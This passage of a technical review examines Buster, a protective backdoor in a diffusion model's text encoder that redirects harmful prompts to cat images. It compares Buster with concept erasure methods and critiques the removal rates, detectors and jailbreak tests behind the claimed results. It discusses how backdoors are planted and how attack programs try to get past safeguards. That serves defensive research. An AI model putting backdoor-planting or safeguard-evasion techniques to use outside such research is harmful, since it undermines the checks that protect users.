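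For nudity, partial redirection can be better than complete redirection because the user keeps the harmless part of the picture. *SafeGuider* (2025) is designed to steer an unsafe prompt towards a safe picture that preserves the acceptable parts of the request. It reports removal rates of about 93% to 96% for unsafe themes other than its main one.

Partial redirection may work less well for violence than for nudity. If Buster replaced the people in a prompt about a stabbing with cats but kept the action, the image would show a stabbed cat. Zhao and colleagues do not describe such a case. Both of their examples of partial redirection involve nudity, where removing the people also removes the harm.

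## What Buster's tests show

Zhao and colleagues counted harmful pictures with and without the backdoor, because the printed pictures of cats don't show how often Buster works. Struppek and colleagues had not done this for nudity. Zhao and colleagues also compared Buster with other defences, and in the January version they added tests on unfamiliar prompts and on prompts written by attack programs.

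### The removal rate

Zhao and colleagues report most of the January results as a removal rate:

$$\text{removal rate} = \frac{N_0 - N_1}{N_0}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of images a detector flags from the undefended model on a set of prompts, and $N_1$ is the number it flags from the defended model on the same prompts. If the detector flags 200 images without the defence and 20 with it, the removal rate is 90%. The rate is negative if the detector flags more images with the defence than without it. A model that produced a picture of a cat for every prompt would score 100%, so the rate means little without a check on ordinary prompts.

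On the sexual prompts from I2P, Buster's removal rate was 92.1% with NudeNet as the detector and 95.4% with Q16. On the 4chan prompts it was 100%.

Zhao and colleagues compared these results with nine baselines. Three are Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a defence, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (trained on filtered data), and the Safety Checker. SafeGen changes the U-Net so that it cannot generate sexual images regardless of the prompt, and ESD retrains the U-Net to avoid a named concept. The other four are different strengths of SLD, the method from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which steers each image away from unwanted concepts during generation. ESD came closest to Buster on the sexual prompts, with 88.6% for NudeNet and 75.0% for Q16.

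The December version gives the share of flagged pictures for each method instead of a removal rate:

| Defence | NudeNet, 4chan | NudeNet, sexual | Q16, 4chan | Q16, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 3.6% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Safety Checker | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| SafeGen | 2.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 10.4% |
| ESD | 0.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
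| SLD, maximum | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| SLD, strong | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| SLD, medium | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| SLD, weak | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Buster | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Buster has the lowest share in every column, tied with ESD in the first. The rest of the table looks noisy. Q16 flagged more pictures from sexual prompts with the Safety Checker on than with no defence, even though the Safety Checker can only replace a picture with a black one. Either the two runs used different random numbers or Q16 flags some black images. The weak setting of SLD also left less nudity than the medium and strong settings. Differences of a point or two between methods are therefore not reliable.

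The results for ESD also changed a lot between the two versions of the paper. For sexual prompts, the December shares correspond to removal rates of about 58% with NudeNet and 3% with Q16, compared with 88.6% and 75.0% in January. Zhao and colleagues did not develop ESD, so the change must come from the test or from the variant of ESD they used. Buster's lead over ESD on these prompts, measured with NudeNet, shrank from about 29 percentage points to 3.5.

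### How many pictures are behind the percentages

Zhao and colleagues do not report the number of flagged pictures in the main comparison. Readers can still infer some things from the rates, because a rate based on few pictures can take only certain values.

For the sexual prompts, all nine NudeNet rates in the January table correspond to whole numbers out of 228. If the undefended model produced 228 flagged pictures, Buster eliminated 210 of them and ESD 202. Treating each picture as an independent trial gives a 95% confidence interval for the share eliminated of about 88% to 95% for Buster and 84% to 92% for ESD. These intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow, since several pictures can come from the same prompt. The difference of eight pictures could easily be chance.

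The 4chan result is based on much less evidence. Nearly all the 4chan rates in the main table are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the undefended model produced only seven flagged pictures, or a small multiple of seven. If there were seven and the defense removed them all, the removal rate would be 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 100%.

The December figures are also probably based on only a few flagged pictures. Every share in the two 4chan columns is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with testing each method on 500 pictures, five for each of the 100 test prompts. If so, NudeNet flagged 18 pictures without a defence and three with Buster, while Q16 flagged 11 without a defence and one with Buster.

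Another table in the January version conflicts with the perfect score, showing flagged 4chan pictures falling from 7.0% to 1.6%, a reduction of about 77%. The two tables probably cover different sets of pictures. Even if the true removal rate were 77%, a test with seven flagged pictures would still score 100% about one time in six.

The counts are low partly because abusive text often gives the model nothing harmful to draw. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored the same 500 prompts for toxicity, and all scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the 4chan prompts led to fewer unsafe pictures than any of the three other collections tested. The researchers suggest that many of the prompts express opinions or lack visual detail. For example, one prompt that Zhao and colleagues print only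 insults an unnamed man.

The 2,500 rewritten 4chan prompts that kept their harmful content are a better test. Each was used to generate one picture with each encoder. In the December version, Q16 flagged 19.1% of the pictures made with the original encoder (roughly 480) and 0.1% of those made with Buster (two or three), a difference too large to be explained by chance. However, the prompts were not entirely new to Buster, because they paraphrase all 500 originals, and 400 of those were in its training data.

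### What the detectors miss

A removal rate also depends on the detector's settings. NudeNet reports a confidence for each body part it finds, and researchers choose the minimum confidence that counts as a detection. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which uses both detectors, keeps NudeNet's default of 0.6. Q16 compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of embeddings and flags the picture if the closest match is unsafe.

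*UnsafeBench* (2024) measured the accuracy of such detectors on human-labelled pictures using the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses harmful pictures or flags harmless ones. A perfect detector scores 1. NudeNet scored 0.650 on photographs and other real-world images and 0.596 on AI-generated ones. Detectors often missed nudity in an artistic style and pictures arranged in a grid. This matters for Buster because the AI-generated pictures came from Lexica, the same website as the I2P prompts.

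If NudeNet misses half of all naked figures both before and after the defence, both counts are halved and the removal rate is unchanged. The rate is misleading when the missed pictures differ from the others, for example if NudeNet misses painted nudes and Buster redirects prompts for paintings less reliably.

Human labels suggest that the detectors missed many unsafe pictures. Chen and colleagues had three people label each picture that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the 4chan prompts, and used the majority label. Nudity appeared in 15.0% of the pictures, and 23.1% were unsafe in some way. Zhao and colleagues generated their own pictures from the original 4chan prompts, and the detectors they used flagged between 2.2% and 7.0% of them. The difference in pictures may explain part of the gap.

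A more basic problem with using Q16 on sexual prompts is that, according to *UnsafeBench*, it does not cover sexual content. The 95.4% removal rate must therefore refer mainly to other unpleasant content in images from these prompts, and Buster's 20-point lead over ESD does not show that it is better at removing nudity.

The CLIP score provides evidence independent of either detector. In the December version, pictures from sexual prompts scored 22.50 against their prompts with the original encoder and 12.32 with Buster. For the 4chan prompts, the score fell from 19.75 to 13.71. Struppek and colleagues measured about 16 for pictures made from unrelated captions, so Buster's pictures had, on average, very little to do with the prompts. This is good evidence that the redirection usually works, but it doesn't show that Buster is better than ESD, which scored 21.41 on the sexual prompts, because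 ESD is meant to remove only the unwanted part of a picture and keep the rest.

### Seven kinds of harm

Most of the baselines target nudity, so Zhao and colleagues tested only Buster on the other six I2P categories. They used only Q16 for these, because NudeNet cannot recognise hate or violence. The table below gives the December results and the F1 scores that *UnsafeBench* reports for Q16 on AI-generated pictures in categories of the same name. The last column shows performance on benign inputs, measured by ImageNet accuracy, which is 69.84% with the original encoder.

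| Category | Pictures flagged by Q16 with Buster | CLIP score against the harmful prompt | F1 score of Q16 | ImageNet accuracy with Buster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.1% | 12.32 | Not covered | 65.21% |
| Hate | 0.0% | 14.15 | 0.336 | 66.20% |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 12.87 | 0.416 | 61.43% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 13.82 | 0.612 | 64.55% |
| Self-harm | 0.0% | 12.34 | 0.521 | 65.17% |
| Shocking content | 0.0% | 13.82 | 0.836 | 59.50% |
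| Illegal activity | 0.0% | 12.59 | 0.497 | 64.41% |

Q16 flagged almost nothing, and Zhao and colleagues describe the results as stable across categories. But the detector's quality varies much more between categories than Buster's scores do. A result of 0.0% is strong evidence for shocking content, where Q16 works well, but weak evidence for hate, where it makes many mistakes. Redirection was also weakest for hate, where the images had the highest CLIP score against the original prompts.

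Chen and colleagues left hate out of their own benchmark. They argue that detecting hate is subjective because it depends heavily on context and often has no distinctive visual sign. A portrait of a man may be hateful only because of its caption. For such prompts, it isn't clear what a low rate of flagged pictures would prove, even with a better detector.

The table also omits the share of pictures flagged when no defence is used. The December version gives that share only for the sexual category and the 4chan set, so readers cannot calculate removal rates for the other six categories.

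### Results from outside

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Buster's results. The closest outside evidence is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, who tested 13 defences on the same 4chan and I2P collections with the same removal-rate formula. The 13 included ESD and SLD but not Buster.

Their ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the Buster paper. Two variants of ESD removed only 6.4% and 10.1% of unsafe pictures on I2P, and both slightly increased the number of unsafe pictures on the 4chan prompts. SLD's maximum setting removed 91.8% on I2P and 97.0% on 4chan. In Buster's December table, the same setting reduced nudity from sexual prompts by only about 40%.

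The two studies tested the methods differently. Chen and colleagues trained ESD on 14 keywords for nudity, violence and horror together, a mixture that ESD handles badly. They also used a different detector, chosen because it agreed well with human labels. Their figures show that the ranking of the methods depends on the set-up, so Buster's first place in one table is not a good guide to its rank in another. The ESD results in the Buster paper could still be correct.

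### Training and test prompts from the same sources

Zhao and colleagues held back a fifth of each collection for testing, so the encoder could not memorise the test prompts. However, the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, and in the January version of the paper they acknowledge that the two sets are very similar.

I2P probably contains near-duplicate prompts because of how Schramowski collected it. The searches returned 6,500 prompts, and according to Chen and colleagues, 4,703 remained after duplicates were removed, so more than a quarter were repeats. Removing exact repeats would leave prompts that differ by only a few words, and people who use image generators often submit the same request several times with small changes. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, the encoder could redirect the second without having learned much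 about nudity.

The split also gives Buster an advantage over the baselines, because only Buster was trained on hundreds of prompts in the same style as the test prompts. Zhao and colleagues used the published versions of ESD, SLD and SafeGen, whose developers had not trained them on I2P's sexual prompts. A fairer comparison would use a prompt collection that is new to every method.

### Unfamiliar prompts

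The January version includes a test of this kind on NSFW-363, a separate collection of 363 harmful prompts. Buster's rate ranged from 78.8% to 97.0% across categories. The highest rate was below the 100% from the main 4chan test, and the lowest was well below every headline figure.

All these rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that each of 11 categories has 33 prompts with one picture each. The lowest rate would then be 26 out of 33 and the highest 32 out of 33, and a single picture would change a category's rate by three percentage points. A category with 29 successes out of 33, or 87.9%, has a 95% interval of about 73% to 95%. The intervals for the lowest and highest categories overlap slightly, at 62% to 89% and 85% to 99%, so the test provides little evidence about which kinds of harm Buster handles best.

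The denominator of a removal rate should be the number of pictures that the detector flagged without the defence, which would normally differ between categories. If it is 33 for every category, either the undefended model produced a harmful picture for every prompt or the figures instead show the share of all pictures that were safe.

The second reading would make the results much weaker. Suppose the undefended model draws something harmful for 13 of the 33 prompts, close to the 39% that Schramowski found for I2P. The other 20 pictures (61%) are then safe without any defence. If Buster raises the number of safe pictures to 26, the safe share is 78.8%, but Buster has removed only six of the 13 harmful pictures, or 46%. The paper's figures are consistent with both readings.

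This test is more relevant to actual use than the main comparison, since the public will not write prompts in the style of one dataset. The results suggest that Buster generalises beyond its training sources but lets through more harmful prompts than one would expect from the headline rates.

### The cost to ordinary prompts

For ordinary test prompts, Zhao and colleagues used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Unlike the harmful test prompts, these captions come from a different source than the training data.

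Buster did little harm to ordinary image generation by these measures. In the January version, the FID rose from 17.04 to 17.86, and the CLIP score fell from 24.65 to 24.13. The December encoder had a worse FID, 18.63, but a slightly better CLIP score, 24.35. In the December comparison, ESD had a lower FID than the undefended model, at 16.19, but its images matched their captions less well, with a CLIP score of 23.41. SLD's maximum setting did worst on both, with an FID of 29.74 and a CLIP score of 22.83. Among the defences in that comparison that change how the model treats the text, Buster had the CLIP score closest to the original model's.

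ImageNet accuracy fell more, from 69.84% to between 59.78% and 65.88% in the January version, depending on the harmful prompts used for training. This is a loss of four to ten points, compared with about half a point for one of Struppek and colleagues' backdoors. In the table above, the December encoder for shocking content had the lowest accuracy, and the one for the 4chan set had the highest, at 67.10%.

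A loss of ten points means that CLIP misclassifies an extra one in ten ImageNet photographs, so the disturbance must extend to many harmless subjects. One would expect the encoder to confuse classes close in meaning to harmful prompts, such as weapons, but these make up a tiny part of the 1,000 classes.

The results may differ because the tests cover different things. COCO captions typically describe scenes like a cow in a field or a kitchen with a ceiling fan, and the training captions contain many similar scenes. ImageNet includes many rarer animals and objects, which the utility loss protects less well. A user who asks for an unusual breed of dog might notice a change that does not show up in the FID or the average CLIP score. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports such changes for other encoder backdoors.

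These losses also come from encoders that each cover one category or the 4chan set. A safeguard for general use would need to redirect all the categories at once, which could cause larger losses.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

COCO captions are easy cases because they don't resemble requests for violence or nudity. The 4chan prompts, rewritten to remove most of their harmful content, are harder. In the January version, their CLIP score fell from 19.54 with the original encoder to 18.02 with Buster. This drop is about three times the drop for COCO captions, which suggests that Buster redirects some harmless prompts.

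When Buster redirected the harmful rewrites in the December version, their score fell by 6.09. If full redirection lowers the score by about six points, Buster could have produced the average drop of 1.52 by fully redirecting about a quarter of the cleaned prompts and leaving the others alone. A slight shift in most of them could also have produced the same average.

Some of these redirections may be correct, since Q16 still flagged 3.3% of the images generated from the cleaned prompts with the original encoder. To separate the correct redirections from the mistakes, someone would have to label each prompt and count the harmless ones that produced a cat.

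The January encoder did better here than the December one, whose score fell by 2.60. The paired prompts were meant to produce this improvement. But the January encoder also redirects harmful 4chan prompts a little less strongly, and a weaker backdoor would spoil fewer harmless prompts even without the pairs.

### Prompts written by attack programs

The December version ends by stating that Buster "currently lacks effective resistance against jailbreak attacks", meaning prompts built to get past a safeguard. In the January version, Zhao and colleagues report that Buster resists these attacks effectively. They tested it on prompts from four attack programs and measured removal rates from 92.49% against MMP-Attack to 95.64% against SneakyPrompt. On the same tests, the rates were 84.98% to 88.98% for ESD and 25.71% to 33.64% for the Safety Checker.

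Buster's developers attribute the result to its ability to generalise. They argue that because Buster responds to a concept rather than a fixed trigger word, it should also recognise that concept in strange wording. The generated training examples may also have helped, though no test isolates their contribution.

The strength of this evidence depends on which model the programs were trying to defeat. Zhao and colleagues describe an opponent who knows about the safeguard and searches for prompts that avoid it, but they never state that the programs searched against Buster's own encoder. If the programs searched against the original Stable Diffusion instead, the test shows only that prompts written for an undefended model usually fail on a defended one. A search against Buster could find prompts that work much more often, because the program would discard any that produce a cat and keep looking.

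Attack prompts that are not tailored to a particular defence can still separate good defences from bad ones. Chen and colleagues tested all 13 methods on one set of such prompts for nudity. The removal rate was 6% for a method that only tells the generator what to avoid, and 92% for one that searches for attack prompts while retraining the text encoder to resist them. Buster's rates are close to 92%, but they were measured with different prompts and detectors.

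But Zhao and colleagues assume an opponent who has downloaded the model and can run it without limit. Such a person would search for attacks using the defended model itself. Farashah and colleagues tested their erasure of celebrities under those conditions. Buster needs the same kind of test before its rates of 92% to 96% can count as evidence that it withstands a determined user.

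## Redirecting concepts without a backdoor: concept erasure methods

ESD, which came closest to Buster on sexual prompts, is a concept erasure method. Such methods change a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Some of them replace the concept with a substitute, much as a protective backdoor does, but their developers don't call the result a backdoor. Two early examples from 2023 change the U-Net instead of the text encoder.

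### Turning Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) wanted to let creators opt out of a model without the model having to be retrained from scratch. Their method, concept ablation, overwrites the unwanted concept with an "anchor", a broader or similar concept that the developer chooses. The anchor corresponds to a backdoor's target.

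One of their examples replaces Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, with an ordinary cat:

1. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, and the original model generates 1,000 pictures from them.
2. A program replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt.
3. Training adds noise to a cat picture and has the U-Net estimate the noise twice, once with each prompt. It then adjusts the weights to bring the "Grumpy Cat" estimate closer to the "cat" estimate.

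The loss for the last step is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t \left\lVert \text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c^*) \right\rVert\right]$$

Here $c$ is the anchor prompt, $c^*$ is the prompt with the unwanted concept, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the step. "sg" means that training treats the first estimate as fixed. A second term, the ordinary training loss on the cat pictures, keeps the word "cat" working normally. The two terms serve the same purposes as the backdoor loss and the utility loss, respectively.

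Kumari and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which they paired the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat and then trained the model as usual. Gu and colleagues had planted their backdoor in the same way, by relabelling photographs of stop signs. Training with the simpler version was slower and gave worse results for some characters.

Ablating a concept took about five minutes. The method also made the model less likely to reproduce pictures it had memorised from its training data. For eight prompts known to cause this, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. Training the model to draw the unwanted concept badly, without using an anchor, did more damage to related concepts. For example, removing the robot R2-D2 this way also spoiled pictures of BB-8, another *Star Wars* robot.

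Concept ablation, like a list of words, can miss prompts that refer to a concept without naming it. After the researchers ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. They could ablate that phrase too, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

### Calculating new weights instead of training them

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did without training altogether. Their method, UCE, uses the fact that each cross-attention layer computes its keys and values by multiplying the prompt's embedding by a matrix $W$. UCE looks for a new matrix that gives the unwanted concept the keys and values of another concept:

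$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to edit, $c_i$ is the embedding of one of them, and $c_i^*$ is the embedding of its target. $P$ is a set of concepts whose keys and values should stay the same. A formula gives the best matrix directly:

$$W = W^{\text{old}} A B^{-1}$$

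Here $A$ is the sum of $c_i^* c_i^T$ over the edited concepts plus the sum of $c_j c_j^T$ over the preserved ones. $B$ is the same with $c_i$ in place of $c_i^*$.

The calculation takes less than a minute. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, the developer sets the target to "art". To erase nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used an empty prompt as the target.

A toy example shows how the two sums compete. Suppose that each embedding is a single number and $W^{\text{old}}$ is 1. The unwanted concept has the embedding 1, its target has 0, and a concept to preserve has 0.5. The formula gives

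$$W = \frac{0 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.2$$

The output for the unwanted concept falls from 1 to 0.2, close to the target, but the output for the preserved concept also falls, from 0.5 to 0.1. Real embeddings have many more numbers (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so they can point in different directions and conflict less.

Erasing many artists at once still degrades a model's other images. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions (multiplied by 100) was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the original model. With 500 erased, it dropped to 21.06, and the FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images. Another possible explanation is that a single matrix cannot satisfy so many conflicting constraints.

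Later methods build on the same formula. MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters with a similar calculation, so it can erase up to 100 concepts, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

### How these methods compare with encoder backdoors

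The U-Net works with the product $Wc$, so a developer can redirect a concept by changing either factor. An encoder backdoor changes the embedding $c$, and UCE changes the matrix $W$. If either worked perfectly, the U-Net would receive the target's keys and values.

| Method | What the developer changes | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word erasure in *Rickrolling the Artist* | Text encoder | A listed word | The same prompt without the word |
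| Buster | Text encoder | A meaning learned from example prompts | A prompt about a cat |
| Concept ablation | U-Net, usually its cross-attention layers | Prompts that name the concept | A broader or similar concept |
| UCE | Key and value matrices in the U-Net | The embedding of the concept's name | Another concept or the empty prompt |

ESD doesn't fit this table as well because the developer specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) explains that ESD takes the difference between the noise estimates with and without the concept, and trains the model to move in the opposite direction.

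### Does the word "backdoor" describe a real difference?

The best argument for distinguishing backdoors from concept erasure is that a backdoor can leave the original concept intact. In the Cyrillic "o" example, the encoder has learned a special response to a character that has nothing to do with boats or Rick Astley, and a user who replaces it with a Latin "o" gets the boat back. Other people can also search for such a narrow trigger. Wei and colleagues describe a group of defences that recover a backdoor's trigger and then use it to remove the backdoor. Such a defence would probably find no trigger in a model that has simply stopped drawing Grumpy Cat.

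The target can be just as distinctive. Gu and colleagues' definition requires an output that an honestly trained model would not produce. Drawing a cat when asked for naked runners meets this requirement, but drawing an ordinary cat when asked for "Grumpy Cat" doesn't, because a model trained without images of Grumpy Cat might do the same.

The argument on the other side is that the training is nearly identical. Bui and colleagues write the objective that many erasure methods share as

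$$\min_{\theta'} \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_\theta(c_n) \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the change. The first term moves the erased concept $c_e$ to the target $c_t$, and the second keeps a neutral concept $c_n$ where it was. These are a backdoor loss and a utility loss, measured on the U-Net's noise estimates instead of the encoder's embeddings. Nor does erasure necessarily remove the model's ability to draw the concept, as the "starry night" prompt showed. Secrecy doesn't separate the two either, since a protective backdoor doesn't need it.

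The label can also obscure what a method does. Wei and colleagues list backdoors as threats to diffusion models and concept suppression methods as countermeasures, so a protective backdoor belongs on both lists. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) describe Buster as a semantic backdoor and discuss it alongside methods that intervene while the model generates a picture, but Buster retrains the encoder before generation starts.

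The second argument is stronger for erased words and names. There, the trigger is the unwanted concept itself and the target is a sensible substitute, so the term "backdoor" mostly reflects the technique's origin. When the trigger is an arbitrary character, the term describes a real difference. Buster and THEMIS fall in between because their triggers are meaningful but their replacements, a cat or a teapot, are arbitrary.

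### Near, distant and empty targets

Research on concept erasure has examined the choice of target more closely than research on backdoors has. Kumari and colleagues replaced Grumpy Cat with a British Shorthair and with "Felidae", the cat family. Both targets worked well, but both are close to the original concept. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, by Bui and colleagues, covers a much wider range of targets.

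They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main class and four related ones. To find classes related to the English springer, a breed of spaniel, they generated 500 pictures of it and recorded which other classes an image classifier included in its ten best guesses. The Clumber spaniel was among the guesses for 315 pictures and the border collie for 39.

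In each group, the researchers then erased the same concept with seven different targets. After each erasure they generated 500 pictures of every class and counted how many the classifier still recognised within its five best guesses. The results were similar in all five groups:

| Target | Example for the English springer | Effect on the erased concept | Effect on related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
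| Synonym | "Springer spaniel" | Weakest erasure | Least damage |
| Two near concepts | "Clumber spaniel" | Effective erasure | Less damage than with any other effective target |
| General concept | "Dog" | Slightly weaker erasure | Noticeable damage |
| Two unrelated concepts | An object from another group | Effective erasure | About as much damage as the empty prompt |
| Empty prompt | No text | Complete erasure | Large damage |

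Erasing a concept mostly damaged the model's ability to draw similar ones. Erasing the English springer made the model worse at drawing other spaniels but hardly affected how it drew trucks. But oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model already drew these two less reliably than the other classes.

Based on these results, Bui and colleagues developed AGE, a method that chooses the target automatically. During training, AGE searches a list of 100 concepts close to the erased one for those that the erasure disturbs most, and uses a mixture of them as the target. The researchers tried four sources for the list while erasing five classes and preserving five others:

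| Source of possible targets | Pictures in which the classifier no longer found the erased class | Pictures in which it still found the preserved class |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 1.0% | 96.2% |
| Look-alikes suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet class names | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's vocabulary | 85.0% | 87.6% |

This is the clearest numerical evidence that a target can be too close to the concept being erased. For "church", ChatGPT's list led the search to "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", so the model kept drawing something that looked like a church.

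Averaged over four sets of five erased classes, the classifier still recognised 95.6% of pictures of the preserved classes with AGE, compared with 66.5% with concept ablation and 49.5% with UCE. However, AGE differs from these methods in more than its target, and the UCE result is surprisingly bad. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase all ten of the same classes at once, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02. When Bui and colleagues used it to erase five, the score fell from 26.4 to 21.4. The two groups probably ran UCE with different settings.

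The evidence on nudity is weaker because the researchers did not repeat the seven-target comparison for it. With AGE, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 1.53% of pictures from I2P prompts at a confidence threshold of 0.5, compared with 2.36% for ESD and 3.42% for UCE. At a threshold of 0.3, an earlier method by members of the same group did better than AGE, with 3.64% to AGE's 5.06%. During its search, AGE used "model", "drawing" and "toy" as targets, which are related to nudity but less closely tied to the most sensitive body parts.

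These findings are compatible with the experiments on encoder backdoors, where the target made little difference, because none of those experiments compared near targets with distant ones. Buster's four targets were all distant, and Bui and colleagues also found little difference between distant targets. The neutral words that replaced celebrities' names were all near targets.

A useful experiment would be to train Buster twice, once with the cat as the target and once with a clothed person. If the results from concept erasure also hold for Buster, the clothed-person target should do less damage to harmless prompts about swimmers or ballet dancers. However, some nudity might remain.

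### Giving each unsafe prompt its own safe target

A text encoder can also learn a different target for each prompt. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) trains the encoder to give an unsafe sentence the embedding that the original encoder would give a cleaned-up version of it. According to Yousaf and colleagues, part of the loss is the negative cosine similarity between these two embeddings, which is also Buster's backdoor loss. Safe-CLIP also retrains the image encoder and uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts and images together and pushes others apart.

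Safe-CLIP reduced CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures by about 22% on standard benchmarks. Yousaf and colleagues attribute this partly to badly matched pairs. In one pair, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and its "safe" counterpart describes a cake on a table next to fruit. The contrastive loss also pushes the unsafe caption away from better substitutes in the same batch, such as a child sitting at a table with food.

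SafeR-CLIP instead matches each unsafe caption with the most similar safe caption available. It recovered up to 8 percentage points of the lost accuracy with comparable safety. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the target because SafeR-CLIP also changed the contrastive loss and trained on easier pairs first. Buster lost four to ten points on ImageNet with a single, distant target, so using a separate target for each prompt doesn't guarantee less damage.

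*SafeText* has no target at all. It fine-tunes the text encoder by minimising

$$L_u - \lambda L_e$$

where $L_u$ is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of safe prompts, and $L_e$ is the same distance for unsafe prompts. The minus sign rewards the encoder for moving unsafe prompts away from their original embeddings, in any direction. Training used 30,000 prompts of each kind from the image-sharing website Civitai.

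On four collections of unsafe prompts, SafeText removed 98.7% to 99.4% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. Suppressing nudity therefore doesn't require a fixed target. The main reasons to choose one carefully are to control what the user sees instead and to protect related prompts.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Some recent methods leave both the text encoder and the U-Net unchanged. PromptSan, introduced by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, uses a classifier that estimates from a prompt's embedding whether the prompt is harmful. If the classifier flags the prompt, one version of PromptSan finds the tokens that contribute most to that classification and adjusts their embeddings to lower the classifier's score. The other version adds a suffix of 20 learned vectors, trained to make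 harmful prompts produce safe pictures.

Xie and colleagues tested PromptSan on I2P with NudeNet, the same benchmark and detector that *SafeText* used. The next table shows both sets of results, converted to the percentage of detected body parts that each method removed.

| Method | What it changes | Removed, test by Xie and colleagues | Removed, *SafeText* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | U-Net | 44% | Not tested |
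| Concept ablation | U-Net | 85% | Not tested |
| ESD | U-Net | 88% | 87% |
| MACE | U-Net | 88% | 91% |
| PromptSan, adjusted tokens | Prompt embedding | 93% | Not tested |
| PromptSan, suffix | Prompt embedding | 94% | Not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Not tested | 96% |
| SafeText | Text encoder | Not tested | 99% |

The two tests gave similar results for ESD and MACE, which suggests they are roughly comparable. Buster's developers also measured about 89% for ESD. But *SafeText* used only the 229 I2P prompts that a language model judged unsafe, while Xie and colleagues used all 4,703 and also counted armpits, bellies and feet. Those made up 295 of the 659 body parts detected in the original model's pictures. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little.

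UCE's results vary much more between studies. Xie and colleagues found that UCE left nearly four times as many exposed body parts as concept ablation. Bui and colleagues found the opposite, with nudity in 3.42% of pictures for UCE and 9.27% for concept ablation. Both groups used I2P prompts, NudeNet and Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the choice of settings or published weights probably matters as much as the method.

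*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) again gives each prompt its own target. A language model rewrites unsafe prompts as safe ones with a similar meaning, and 572 pairs remain after checks on the rewrites and the pictures they produce. The method then trains a vector that is placed before the prompt. With this vector, the U-Net's noise estimate for an unsafe prompt should resemble the estimate for its safe rewrite and differ from the original estimate.

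PromptSafe also estimates how toxic each prompt is and scales the vector to match, so a harmless prompt should get almost none of it. A backdoor in the encoder has no separate control like this. Across four kinds of unsafe content, PromptSafe cut the share of unsafe pictures from 38.19% to 2.36%, compared with 11.07% for UCE and 8.33% for SafeGuider. These figures come from a different detector and cover violent, political and disturbing pictures too, so they don't belong in the table above.

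*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) uses the generated picture as well as the prompt. When the nudity detector NudeNet flags a picture, a language model proposes words to add to the prompt. The system keeps those that make new pictures look more like 25 known safe examples and less like 25 unsafe ones. This requires generating 180 rough pictures for each flagged prompt. DiSCO lowered the average rate of successful attacks from 32.9% to 18.8% across four attacks, four undefended models and four existing defences. Because it needs no access to the model's weights, a developer could also add it to a model that already has a protective backdoor.

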